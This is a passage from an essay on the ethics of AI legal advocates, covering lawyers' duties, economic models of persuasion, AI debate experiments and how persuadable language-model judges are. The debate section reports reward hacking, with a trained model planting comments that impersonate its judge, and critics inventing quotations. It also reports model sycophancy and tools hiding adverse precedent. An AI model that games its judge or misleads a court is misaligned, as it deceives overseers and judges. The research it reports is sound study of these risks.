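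A defender of the lawyer can reply that AI has created no new moral problem, because insurers have always been able to outspend homeowners. This is true, and Luban's objection applies just as well to an insurer that wins with twenty human associates. But AI could change how often such mismatches happen. If cheap tools are nearly as good as expensive ones, homeowners will often find the decision themselves, as Unikowsky's hope for better-matched advocates suggests, and the excuse will become more believable. It will become less believable if insurers can pay for private data and thousands of test runs that produce better arguments.

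A developer also can't easily use this excuse. A lawyer can cite a duty of loyalty to a particular client. A company that trains a tool to win has no client in the insurance case and owes nobody zealous advocacy, so the first link in Luban's chain is missing. The company could argue that lawyers need good tools to do their duty. That would justify building a capable tool, but would not by itself justify training it to mislead judges.

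### Justice in each case, or fidelity to law

If the system does not always excuse the lawyer, the lawyer needs another guide. William Simon, in *The Practice of Justice* (1998), argues that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. By justice he means something close to the legal merits, including the purposes behind the law, so his view does not license lawyers to act on their politics. When the opponent is capable and the judge attentive, the lawyer can usually argue for the client and leave the result to them, but the lawyer takes on more responsibility for the result when the procedure is working less well. Tucsa (2014), in a master's thesis on Fuller, classes this as a "contextual judgment" view. On Simon's approach, the insurer's lawyer should probably tell the court about the out-of-state decision, even though no rule requires it.

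An obvious worry is that the client hired an advocate, but the lawyer is acting as a judge and is badly placed to do so. The insurer's lawyer has heard mainly the insurer's story and depends on the insurer for fees. But lawyers already make similar judgments when they choose clients and reject arguments as too weak to file, and the judge in the homeowner's case cannot correct for a decision that nobody mentions.

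Simon's view assumes that someone who knows the case exercises this judgment. When a model writes the draft, it is not obvious who does. The insurer's lawyer can judge only the choices they see, and the tool may have found the out-of-state decision and dropped it before the lawyer saw the draft. The developer made some of the choices in advance, through training and standing instructions, but a policy written for every case cannot account for the circumstances of this one. The model might weigh those circumstances itself, but then thousands of firms would be relying on much the same sense of justice, and any mistake in it would be repeated across all their cases. A tool could leave the decision with the lawyer by listing the significant authorities and facts it omitted and why. The lawyer could then exercise the discretion Simon describes, although a busy lawyer might still skip the list.

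Bradley Wendel thinks lawyers should not have this discretion. His *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice and still have to live together. The law settles many of their disagreements for practical purposes, through procedures that give each citizen a say. A lawyer undoes that settlement by acting on a private view of justice, or by twisting the law to get a client something it does not provide. Wendel thinks lawyers should serve their clients' legal entitlements, which may be less than the clients want. He gives advocates in court more room than advisers, because an opponent and a judge will test what an advocate says, while often nobody tests private advice.

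Suppose a state requires landlords to give thirty days' notice before they file for eviction. A tenant's lawyer should insist on the rule even if she finds it unfair to landlords, and a landlord's lawyer should not invent a reading to avoid it. If the landlord asks an AI tool whether ten days would do, the tool might estimate a 5% chance that this tenant will challenge the notice, and recommend ten days. The estimate may be accurate, but Wendel would have to call the recommendation bad legal advice, because it treats the law as a risk to manage and leaves out what the law permits. A tool built to predict wins will give this kind of advice unless its designers separate what the client is entitled to from what the client can get.

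Wendel's standard would probably be easier than Simon's to build into a tool. Experienced lawyers could check whether a draft rests on a plausible reading of the law, and they would agree about that more often than about what justice requires. The weakness of Wendel's standard is that the law itself may be unjust. Luban gives the lawyer's conscience priority over the institutions in which lawyers work, and he reports that Simon, Wendel and the legal scholar Norman Spaulding have all criticized him for it. A lawyer can refuse, as a matter of conscience, to help enforce a cruel but valid law. Replacing the lawyer with a tool built strictly on fidelity to law would remove the possibility of refusal, because the tool would help enforce that law.

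### People who would otherwise argue alone

Much of the case for partisan advocacy assumes that both sides have an advocate, but many people in American civil cases have none. The Constitution gives poor defendants a right to a lawyer in serious criminal cases, but generally not to tenants facing eviction. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without an AI advocate, most of these people would realistically have to argue their cases themselves.

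Luban takes his moral basis for helping them from the philosopher Alan Donagan, who argued that we fail to respect a person's dignity if we refuse even provisionally to treat their account of a serious matter as given in good faith. Courts must therefore let litigants tell their stories and argue their view of the law. But many people cannot do this well enough for a court to follow them. Clarence Gideon, whose case later established the right to a lawyer in serious criminal trials, first had to defend himself against a charge of breaking and entering. He spent most of his time trying to prove that he had not been drunk, which was irrelevant, and missed the real weaknesses in the state's case. Luban compares the advocate to an interpreter for someone who doesn't speak the court's language.

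The interpreter in this comparison does not have to be human. If an AI advocate turns a tenant's confused account of mold and unpaid rent into a defense that the judge can understand, the court has heard the tenant. Gideon would have been better off with such a tool than he was alone. If dignity requires courts to hear people, and a cheap tool makes this possible, then a rule that keeps the tool from people who cannot afford lawyers needs a strong justification, such as evidence that the tool often leaves them worse off.

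Luban's own account of dignity complicates this, because he suspects that dignity belongs to relationships between people rather than to each person alone. An AI advocate can help with the relationship between the tenant and the judge who listens to her, but software may be unable to replace a lawyer who takes a despised client's side. If a court gave human lawyers to defendants who could pay and software to those who could not, the poorer defendants might reasonably conclude that the state did not think their cases worth a person's time. This would be a humiliation even if the software won as often. It is a reason against using AI to replace lawyers whom people already have a right to, but a much weaker reason against giving AI to a tenant who would otherwise have nobody.

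The argument from dignity also limits what the AI advocate may do. The court has to hear the client's story, and Luban accepts that a lawyer may make that story clearer and stronger than the client could. But a lawyer can embellish the story so much that it is no longer the client's. A tool that tried twenty versions of the tenant's account on a simulated judge and filed the most successful one could easily go that far. The tenant might then have to answer questions about a version of events they barely recognize.

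An AI tool can honestly supply most of what a self-represented litigant lacks. Raising a defense the litigant has never heard of helps a great deal and requires hiding nothing. Leaving out a decision that goes against a tenant is harder to justify. Rule 3.3 binds lawyers, so a tenant who files a brief without a lawyer does not break it by omitting the decision, and the landlord may well have a lawyer who should have found it. Freedman's concern for the weaker party and Luban's doubts about uneven contests both make this omission easier to forgive than the same omission by the landlord's lawyer. But it still deprives the judge of law the judge needs, and sometimes the opponent has no lawyer either. In a custody dispute between two parents without lawyers, an AI advocate that hides a controlling case to help one of them may take advantage of someone just as poor, and the result will also affect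 a child who has no advocate.

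## Does competition between one-sided advocates bring out the truth?

Luban complains that nobody has shown the adversary system to find the truth better than the alternatives. This is hard to test with court records, because they rarely show which side was right. Economists have instead built mathematical models of advocates who choose what evidence a judge sees. AI researchers have had language models argue for opposite answers to questions whose correct answer is known, and counted how often the judge picks it.

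### A prosecutor who never lies

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor doesn't know whether a particular defendant is guilty, but chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full results truthfully.

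If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and there is no investigation, the judge acquits them all, since each is only 30% likely to be guilty. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with a less accurate investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, which is just enough to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

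No other design gets the prosecutor more convictions. The judge convicts on a given result only if at least half of the people who get it are guilty, so with 30 guilty defendants she can convict at most 60 people. To reach 60, the investigation must incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clear the other 40. In general, if a share *p* of defendants is guilty and the judge requires a probability of guilt of at least *t*, with *t* larger than *p*, the prosecutor can get a share *p*/*t* of defendants convicted.

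The outcome therefore depends heavily on the standard of proof. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a 90% probability of guilt, the prosecutor can convict only about 33 of the 100 defendants, about 3 of whom are innocent. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, so the example's 50% threshold fits a civil suit better than a criminal trial.

Suppose a burglar left a shoe print and some blood. A DNA test would settle who did it, while comparing shoe sizes would implicate the burglar and many innocent people. A prosecutor who wanted only convictions might compare shoe sizes and skip the DNA test. The judge could prevent this by announcing in advance that she will acquit any defendant without a DNA test. But in the model she decides after the evidence is in, and by then the matching shoe size makes guilt likely enough for her to convict.

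Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of truthful reporting by citing *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process when they fail to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. *Brady* would require the prosecutor to hand over a DNA result that cleared the defendant, but not to order the test. As Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge, their example exaggerates the prosecutor's control, because a witness nobody looked for may come forward, and the prosecutor would then have to disclose what the witness said.

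A ban on false statements does not stop a tool from choosing which evidence gets created. The prosecutor in the example tells the judge only true things, so a tool that planned the investigation the same way would pass any check for false statements. Human lawyers already choose experts and questions with the result in mind, but a planning tool could test thousands of combinations of tests, experts and questions on a simulated judge, and would come closer to the best combination for its side than a lawyer working from experience. Unlike the prosecutor, civil litigants in American courts can usually keep quiet about an expert they consulted but do not plan to call. If the bakery's first expert blames the skipped service for the broken oven, its lawyer can hire another.

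Past verdicts would not reliably expose the practice. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best design, only 20% of defendants were guilty, and half of those convicted were innocent. If earlier investigations revealed everything, 40% were guilty. A developer who trained a tool on the court's records could not tell which had happened.

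### What an opponent can repair

The prosecutor's design has left 60 defendants facing conviction, half of them guilty. If the defense could order tests too, it would only need one that positively identified 2 of the 30 guilty defendants and revealed nothing about anyone else. Of the remaining 58, 28 (48%) would be guilty, so the judge would acquit all 58. The prosecutor would respond with a test that raised the probability of guilt for most of them back above 50%, and the defense would respond with another test of its own.

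The two sides stop adding evidence only when the judge knows who is guilty. Whenever guilt remains uncertain, one side is losing and can gain by adding evidence. If both sides can produce any evidence they like, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. This follows from a general result in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011). When every party has access to the same evidence and can add whatever it likes to what the others have revealed, an outcome is stable only if no party would gain by revealing more.

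Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had reached a similar conclusion in 1986 for parties who already know the facts and may stay silent but cannot lie. The whole truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. When a judge hears only one party, a sufficiently skeptical judge can assume that anything the party leaves out is bad for it. The party will then disclose everything except the very worst, which the judge infers. With two well-informed opponents, the judge does not need to be as shrewd, because each side exposes what the other leaves out.

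These models leave out the work of finding evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whom a decision maker should employ when nobody can observe how hard someone searches and pay can depend only on the final decision. If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence for both sides, the decision stays balanced, just as if the investigator had found nothing, so it is hard to reward the investigator for searching hard in both directions. Two opposed advocates are easier to motivate, because each one's evidence moves the decision toward the outcome that advocate is paid for. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the result as showing that two advocates either produce more information than one neutral agent or cost less.

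This is probably the best economic argument for partisan lawyers, but it weakens if a court can use software to search for both sides' evidence at little cost.

Competition can also reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies that can each publish trials of only their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both publish, each sells to 34%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by not publishing, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes. If the companies could test each other's drugs, each would want to expose its rival, and consumers could learn everything.

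A plaintiff and a defendant who each hold their own files are in much the same position as drug companies that can't test each other's drugs. Discovery is roughly like letting the companies do so.

### Where the conditions fail in court

An opponent can correct one-sided advocacy only if both sides have access to the same evidence and comparable skill at using it, and the judge draws the right inference when a side stays silent. Litigation does not always meet these conditions.

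Two large companies with good lawyers probably come closest to having equal access to the evidence. Discovery gives each of them much of what the other has, though usually only what it thinks to ask for, as with the bakery's email. In a burglary case, the police collect the blood and the state's laboratory usually tests it, so the defense may learn only what the prosecution chose to find out. In disputes about precedent, both sides have access to the same cases, but that is little help to a party who lacks the skill to use them, such as the homeowner who sues the insurer without a lawyer.

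The right inference from silence is harder to draw than the models suggest. Suppose 30% of bakeries in disputes like this one skipped their oven's service, and 60% of those that had it serviced can produce a receipt. Out of 100 bakeries, 30 have no receipt because they skipped the service and 28 because they lost it, so the chance that a bakery without a receipt skipped the service is 30/58, or about 52%. That chance would be 100% if bakeries that had the service always kept the receipt, and it would stay at 30% if they never did. A judge has to guess how often they keep it. The law also sometimes forbids the inference. For example, a jury may not count a criminal defendant's decision not to testify as evidence of guilt.

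Milgrom and Roberts' result also requires at least one party who wants the truth known, and sometimes neither does. Two divorcing spouses may both want to keep the court from learning about income they never reported to the tax authorities. Their lawyers can fight hard over the house and the pension without either mentioning the unreported income. An AI advocate on each side would not help, because each would serve a client who prefers silence.

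Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can obscure an opponent's information with useless messages, and that the judge reads everything without spending time or effort. Real judges have limited time, and drafting tools make it easy to add another twenty arguments to a brief. Even a judge who finds the decisive point may give it less attention than it deserves.

### Debate between AI models

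In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge with less knowledge or ability decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a model trained to win debates would learn to argue for the truth.

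Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. It was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when six were picked at random. With four pixels, it was right 85.2% of the time when the debaters chose them and 48.2% when they were random. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one, like the prosecutor who chooses the tests but must report the results.

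Later experiments used language. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters argue for two different answers to a question about the story and can quote passages that the system certifies as real. Researchers compare this with "consultancy," in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges were right 84% of the time when humans debated, compared with 74% under consultancy.

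In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% without help to 76%, and the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. That supports Unikowsky's hope that courts would benefit if AI improved the arguments on both sides.

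Much of this gain may have come from letting the judge see parts of a story that the experiment had hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work and finds that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. A jury that did not see an accident is like the judge who has not read the story, while an appeals court that already has the full record is like the judge who has.

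Elasky and colleagues tested this second situation on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second criticized it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. Under the main prompts, hearing a critic as well as the proposer raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

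In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failures, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to summarize its objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds math problems and again finds that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

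This design also differs from any courtroom in that the critic was free to agree with the proposed answer, so its disagreement was informative. The landlord's lawyer will dispute the tenant's brief whether or not it is right, so the judge learns nothing from the objection alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could overcome false beliefs. It collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After consultancy, it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

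An opponent clearly helped these readers, but their 57.6% accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Readers who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate did better but were still not reliable, with 74% of them right. Groups did best when the researchers combined individual votes and gave confident members more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help, which is a little discouraging for juries, although these discussions lasted ten minutes at most.

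Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges in the same project. Carro and colleagues chose judges weaker than the debaters. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Arguments could also make a simulated judge that a law firm uses to score drafts less accurate, and a tool that selects drafts by that judge's verdicts would exploit this weakness.

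### Does training debaters to win help the judge?

Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments from untrained debaters. Training the debaters themselves to win is closer to the worry about AI advocates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that earlier attempts at this had not significantly increased judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate copies of themselves about stories the judges could not see, and found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. When they trained a single consultant to persuade without an opponent, judges did not improve, which suggests that the opponent made the difference.

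Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, and the critic won whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the judge's verdicts, not to train either version.

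Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model's reward kept rising while its real accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only modestly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3%.

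So training debaters to win mostly stopped this judge from getting worse. That is still useful, because someone training a model on tasks without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The standard instructions called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. It had learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. A critic told to attack the solution as strongly as possible ended up behaving the same way. This suggests that an AI advocate told to be candid will not stay candid for long if training rewards only winning.

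When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned in training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to win. The model learned to do whatever was rewarded, so its truthfulness depended on how well the judge could catch errors.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic easily fooled it by inventing quotations, falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply helped, whereas the extra rounds that Elasky and colleagues tested with untrained debaters did not. Even with a stronger judge, Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. Gentzkow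 and Kamenica's model assumes that one side cannot drown out the other in this way. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the problem but left little room to explain a subtle error. Courts also limit length, but they allow up to 13,000 words for a main brief in a federal appeal.

Part of the difficulty was that a critic could know the right answer and still fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

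### How a lawsuit differs from a test question

The solver in the mathematics experiment could win more debates by getting better at mathematics because it could choose its answer, but a lawyer cannot choose the client's facts. Training an AI advocate cannot change whether the tenant paid the March rent. The advocate can still improve honestly, by finding better authorities or by advising a client to settle a weak case. But once it has to argue a side that is wrong on the merits, rewarding it for winning can only train it to persuade the judge of something false. Some debate experiments, such as the one by Arnesen and colleagues, are closer to litigation because they assign wrong answers to half the debaters.

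The experiments also give the two sides a fairer contest than most courts do. The debaters are often copies of one model with the same information, and in the story experiments the system checks every quotation. Nobody has to pay for a longer search. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an insurer with a strong tool faces a homeowner with a weak one, or when only one side holds a document.

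Many legal questions also have no answer that a judge can check. Anyone can see a skipped step in a calculation once the critic points it out. But if the bakery's lawyer argues that the contract's limit on claims was unfair, and the manufacturer's lawyer argues that it was a normal bargain between businesses, no calculation will show which is right. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to be substantially worse at telling sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning on questions like this.

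Even when a question has a definite answer, such as who broke into a house, courts seldom learn it afterward. Kenton and colleagues caught their model fooling the judge because they had the correct answers and could see accuracy fall as the model's reward rose. A developer who trained an AI advocate on verdicts would see only the reward rising.

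## Can judges tell a better argument from a better case?

Persuadability is how much a judge's decision in a given case depends on which advocate argues a side. Researchers can test for it without knowing the right answer to the case, by giving it to a judge many times with different advocates and checking whether the decisions change with the advocates.

Judges should be somewhat persuadable, because a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the judge's mind. But a judge who always sided with the more skillful advocate would rule for the insurer whenever it had one, even if the policy covered the homeowner's claim. A tool built to win can gain more from argument alone when the judge is easier to persuade.

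### The same cases with different advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested language models as judges. They wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the United States federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. The models saw a short summary of the facts and the central legal question.

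Four models served as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from only the facts and the legal question. It wrote five more after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That made 300 arguments per advocate and 1,200 in total. The models were told to make the strongest possible argument while staying honest and faithful to the facts.

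Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judge configurations, from small open models to the leading commercial models of late 2025. They ran most models at both a higher and a lower reasoning setting. A judge read one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided as a court in that country would. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate got the stronger side about as often as the weaker one. Each advocate would therefore win about half of its cases before a judge that ignored the arguments, even if that judge strongly favored one party.

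For any two advocates, the persuadability score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their wins and *n* is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score is the distance from an even split, so it runs from 0, when each advocate wins half the time, to 0.5, when one always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between about 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04, because random results rarely split exactly in half. Every judge scored too high for luck alone to plausibly explain the result.

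The leading commercial models were less persuadable than most judges, but the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of the contests they judged. If an insurer used the strongest advocate in 100 evenly balanced disputes and the homeowners used the weakest, the insurer would win 66 to 79 of them with one of these models as the judge, instead of 50. The weakest advocate was usually GPT-4o and the strongest GPT-5.1, so the homeowners might be at a disadvantage only because their model was a year or two out of date.

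None of these verdicts is clearly wrong, since the real judges disagreed too. The better advocate may sometimes have helped the judge see the case more clearly. Suttle and Lillis expect arguments to matter much less when a legal question has a clear answer, but they did not test such questions.

### When a low score is a bad sign

A judge can get a low score because it forms its own view of the case and sticks to it, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and more or less guesses. Suttle and Lillis point out that you can't tell which from the score alone. The judge with the lowest average was GPT-5 nano, a small model run at its minimum reasoning setting.

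To find out why some judges scored low, the researchers asked each one to decide the cases without any arguments. They then presented each case again with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had a low score, changed its answer only 11% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. Claude's low score probably reflects its own view of the cases, while GPT-5 nano seems to agree with whatever argument it reads and to struggle to decide between two opposing ones.

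Claude changed its answer much more often, 55% of the time, when the conversation included its own earlier answer, so that the new argument looked like a user disagreeing with it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A clerk who asked a model for a first impression of a case and then pasted in one side's brief might therefore get a reversal that the brief did not justify.

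The order of the arguments also affected who won. When the researchers reversed the order in which the parties and their arguments appeared in the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of contests, depending on the judge.

| Judge | Average persuadability | Stronger advocate's wins in the most uneven pairing | Changed its answer after a one-sided argument | Changed the winner when the order was reversed |
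|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, higher reasoning | 0.10 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, higher reasoning* | 0.11 | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 0.19 | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.20 | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 63% | 82% | 58% |

*Results from Suttle and Lillis, for arguments written without the real lawyers' points. The last two columns for Gemini come from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.*

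The winner could have changed even without reversing the order, because models also give different answers to an identical question. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who compiled the collection of American cases that Suttle and Lillis drew on, reported this problem in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. When Suttle and Lillis had their own judges decide the cases repeatedly without arguments, the judges gave their usual answer 71% to 97% of the time.

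This instability could explain some of the order effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time. At that rate, it can disagree with itself in up to 15% of pairs of identical runs, so its 11% may have nothing to do with order. Instability is less likely to explain Claude's 18%. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so it should disagree with itself in at most 6% of pairs, unless reading arguments made it less stable.

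Inconsistent rulings on the same brief are a problem for candor as well as fairness. A lawyer who loses after disclosing an unfavorable precedent cannot tell whether the disclosure caused the loss. A tool that compares one run that includes the precedent with one that omits it may also learn to leave it out because of a random difference between the two rulings.

### What model judges respond to

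An advocate can win by raising a point the judge would have missed, or by making the same points sound better. A new point gives the judge something to think about and may improve the decision, while better phrasing only makes the judge more likely to agree.

Suttle and Lillis used summaries of the real lawyers' arguments to test whether stronger models won mainly by thinking of better points. If so, giving every model the lawyers' points should have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker models. The gap narrowed slightly for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by more than chance could explain. In a more direct test, a model that had read the real arguments faced the same model without them. The better-informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, though its win rates were only 51% to 68%.

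So legal content matters, but it does not seem to explain most of the difference between advocates. The rest is not necessarily style, since GPT-5.1 may also have been better at choosing among the available points and applying them to the facts, which most lawyers would count as substance.

Two law graduates each read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when guessing would have produced agreement on about 90. Like the model judges, both graduates preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall. But the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while neither graduate ranked it last. The model judges were evidently responding to something that the graduates did not notice or did not care about.

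Two recent graduates are a poor substitute for experienced judges, and Suttle and Lillis say a comparison with senior lawyers and judges is still needed. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 0.10 is more or less persuadable than the human judge it might assist.

### What briefs reveal about human judges

Researchers can't easily run this experiment on real courts. Judges don't decide the same case repeatedly with different lawyers, and if they did, they would remember the earlier hearings. Most of the evidence on human judges therefore comes from court records, where strong cases and good lawyers often go together.

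In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues tried to predict rulings from the text of briefs in 444 federal employment cases. Each case involved a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Employers filed almost all of these motions, and judges granted 76% of them.

The researchers scored each prediction method on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Writing style predicted very little. The best style measure, the use of hedging words such as "although" and "nevertheless," scored 0.06. The best citation-based model, which used measures such as how often other briefs citing the same cases had won, scored 0.477.

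Tippett and colleagues read that result as strong evidence that good legal research wins cases, but the citation model's score may mostly reflect which side wrote each brief. Employers and employees tend to cite different cases, and knowing only which side had filed the motion gave a score of 0.481. When the researchers looked separately at briefs for and against the motions, the citation model's scores fell to 0.18 and 0.19, so citations still had some predictive value, but much less.

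The remaining correlation could reflect the merits as easily as the lawyering. One of the most predictive citations was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that a personality conflict with a supervisor can be a legitimate reason to fire someone. An employer that cites *Hawkins* may win because its lawyer found a useful precedent, or because the employee really was fired over a personality conflict, in which case a lawyer who had never heard of *Hawkins* might also have won. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate these explanations. A drafting tool that learned from such records to cite *Hawkins* in every employer's brief would copy a feature of strong cases without making any case stronger.

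Employees' briefs also did better when they cited more of the cases that the employer had cited. This fits the standard advice to confront unfavorable law, but it doesn't show that candor helps win cases, because a lawyer with a good answer to an unfavorable precedent has more reason to discuss it. The employer had also already cited these cases, so the judge was going to see them anyway. The result therefore doesn't show whether the tenant's lawyer would gain or lose by disclosing a decision that the landlord's lawyer had missed.

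There is little other research on human judges. Samaha, Heise and Sisk (2020), in *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal*, studied civil appeals in three federal courts and found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive, although lawyers are often told they are. They write that there is plenty of conventional wisdom about how briefs affect rulings but little useful evidence. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, cite earlier research suggesting that oral argument sometimes sways Supreme Court justices. Human judges are probably persuadable to some degree, but no study cited here measures this in a way that can be compared with the models' scores.

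### Would a court find the missing case?

A judge who has both sides' best arguments can at least compare them, but can't weigh the decision missing from the tenant's brief if neither side mentions it. Suttle and Lillis did not test whether judges would notice such an omission. Their judges could draw on legal knowledge from training but could not look anything up. Whether a human court would catch the omission depends on how much research the judge and clerks do themselves.

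Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, traced where federal appeals courts get the cases they cite. They call a citation "sticky" if it appears in both a party's brief and the court's opinion. In 325 opinions, the courts cited 7,552 cases, 49% of which had appeared in the briefs. The parties had cited 23,479 cases, 16% of which appeared in the opinions. Even cases that both sides cited appeared in the opinion only 38% of the time.

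These courts do not rely on the parties for all their law. An appeals court that finds half of its cases itself has a fair chance of finding a decision that a brief left out, especially a leading one from the state's highest court. The practice also seems stable, since a study of a state supreme court in the early 1970s, when lawyers and judges researched in books, found almost the same proportions.

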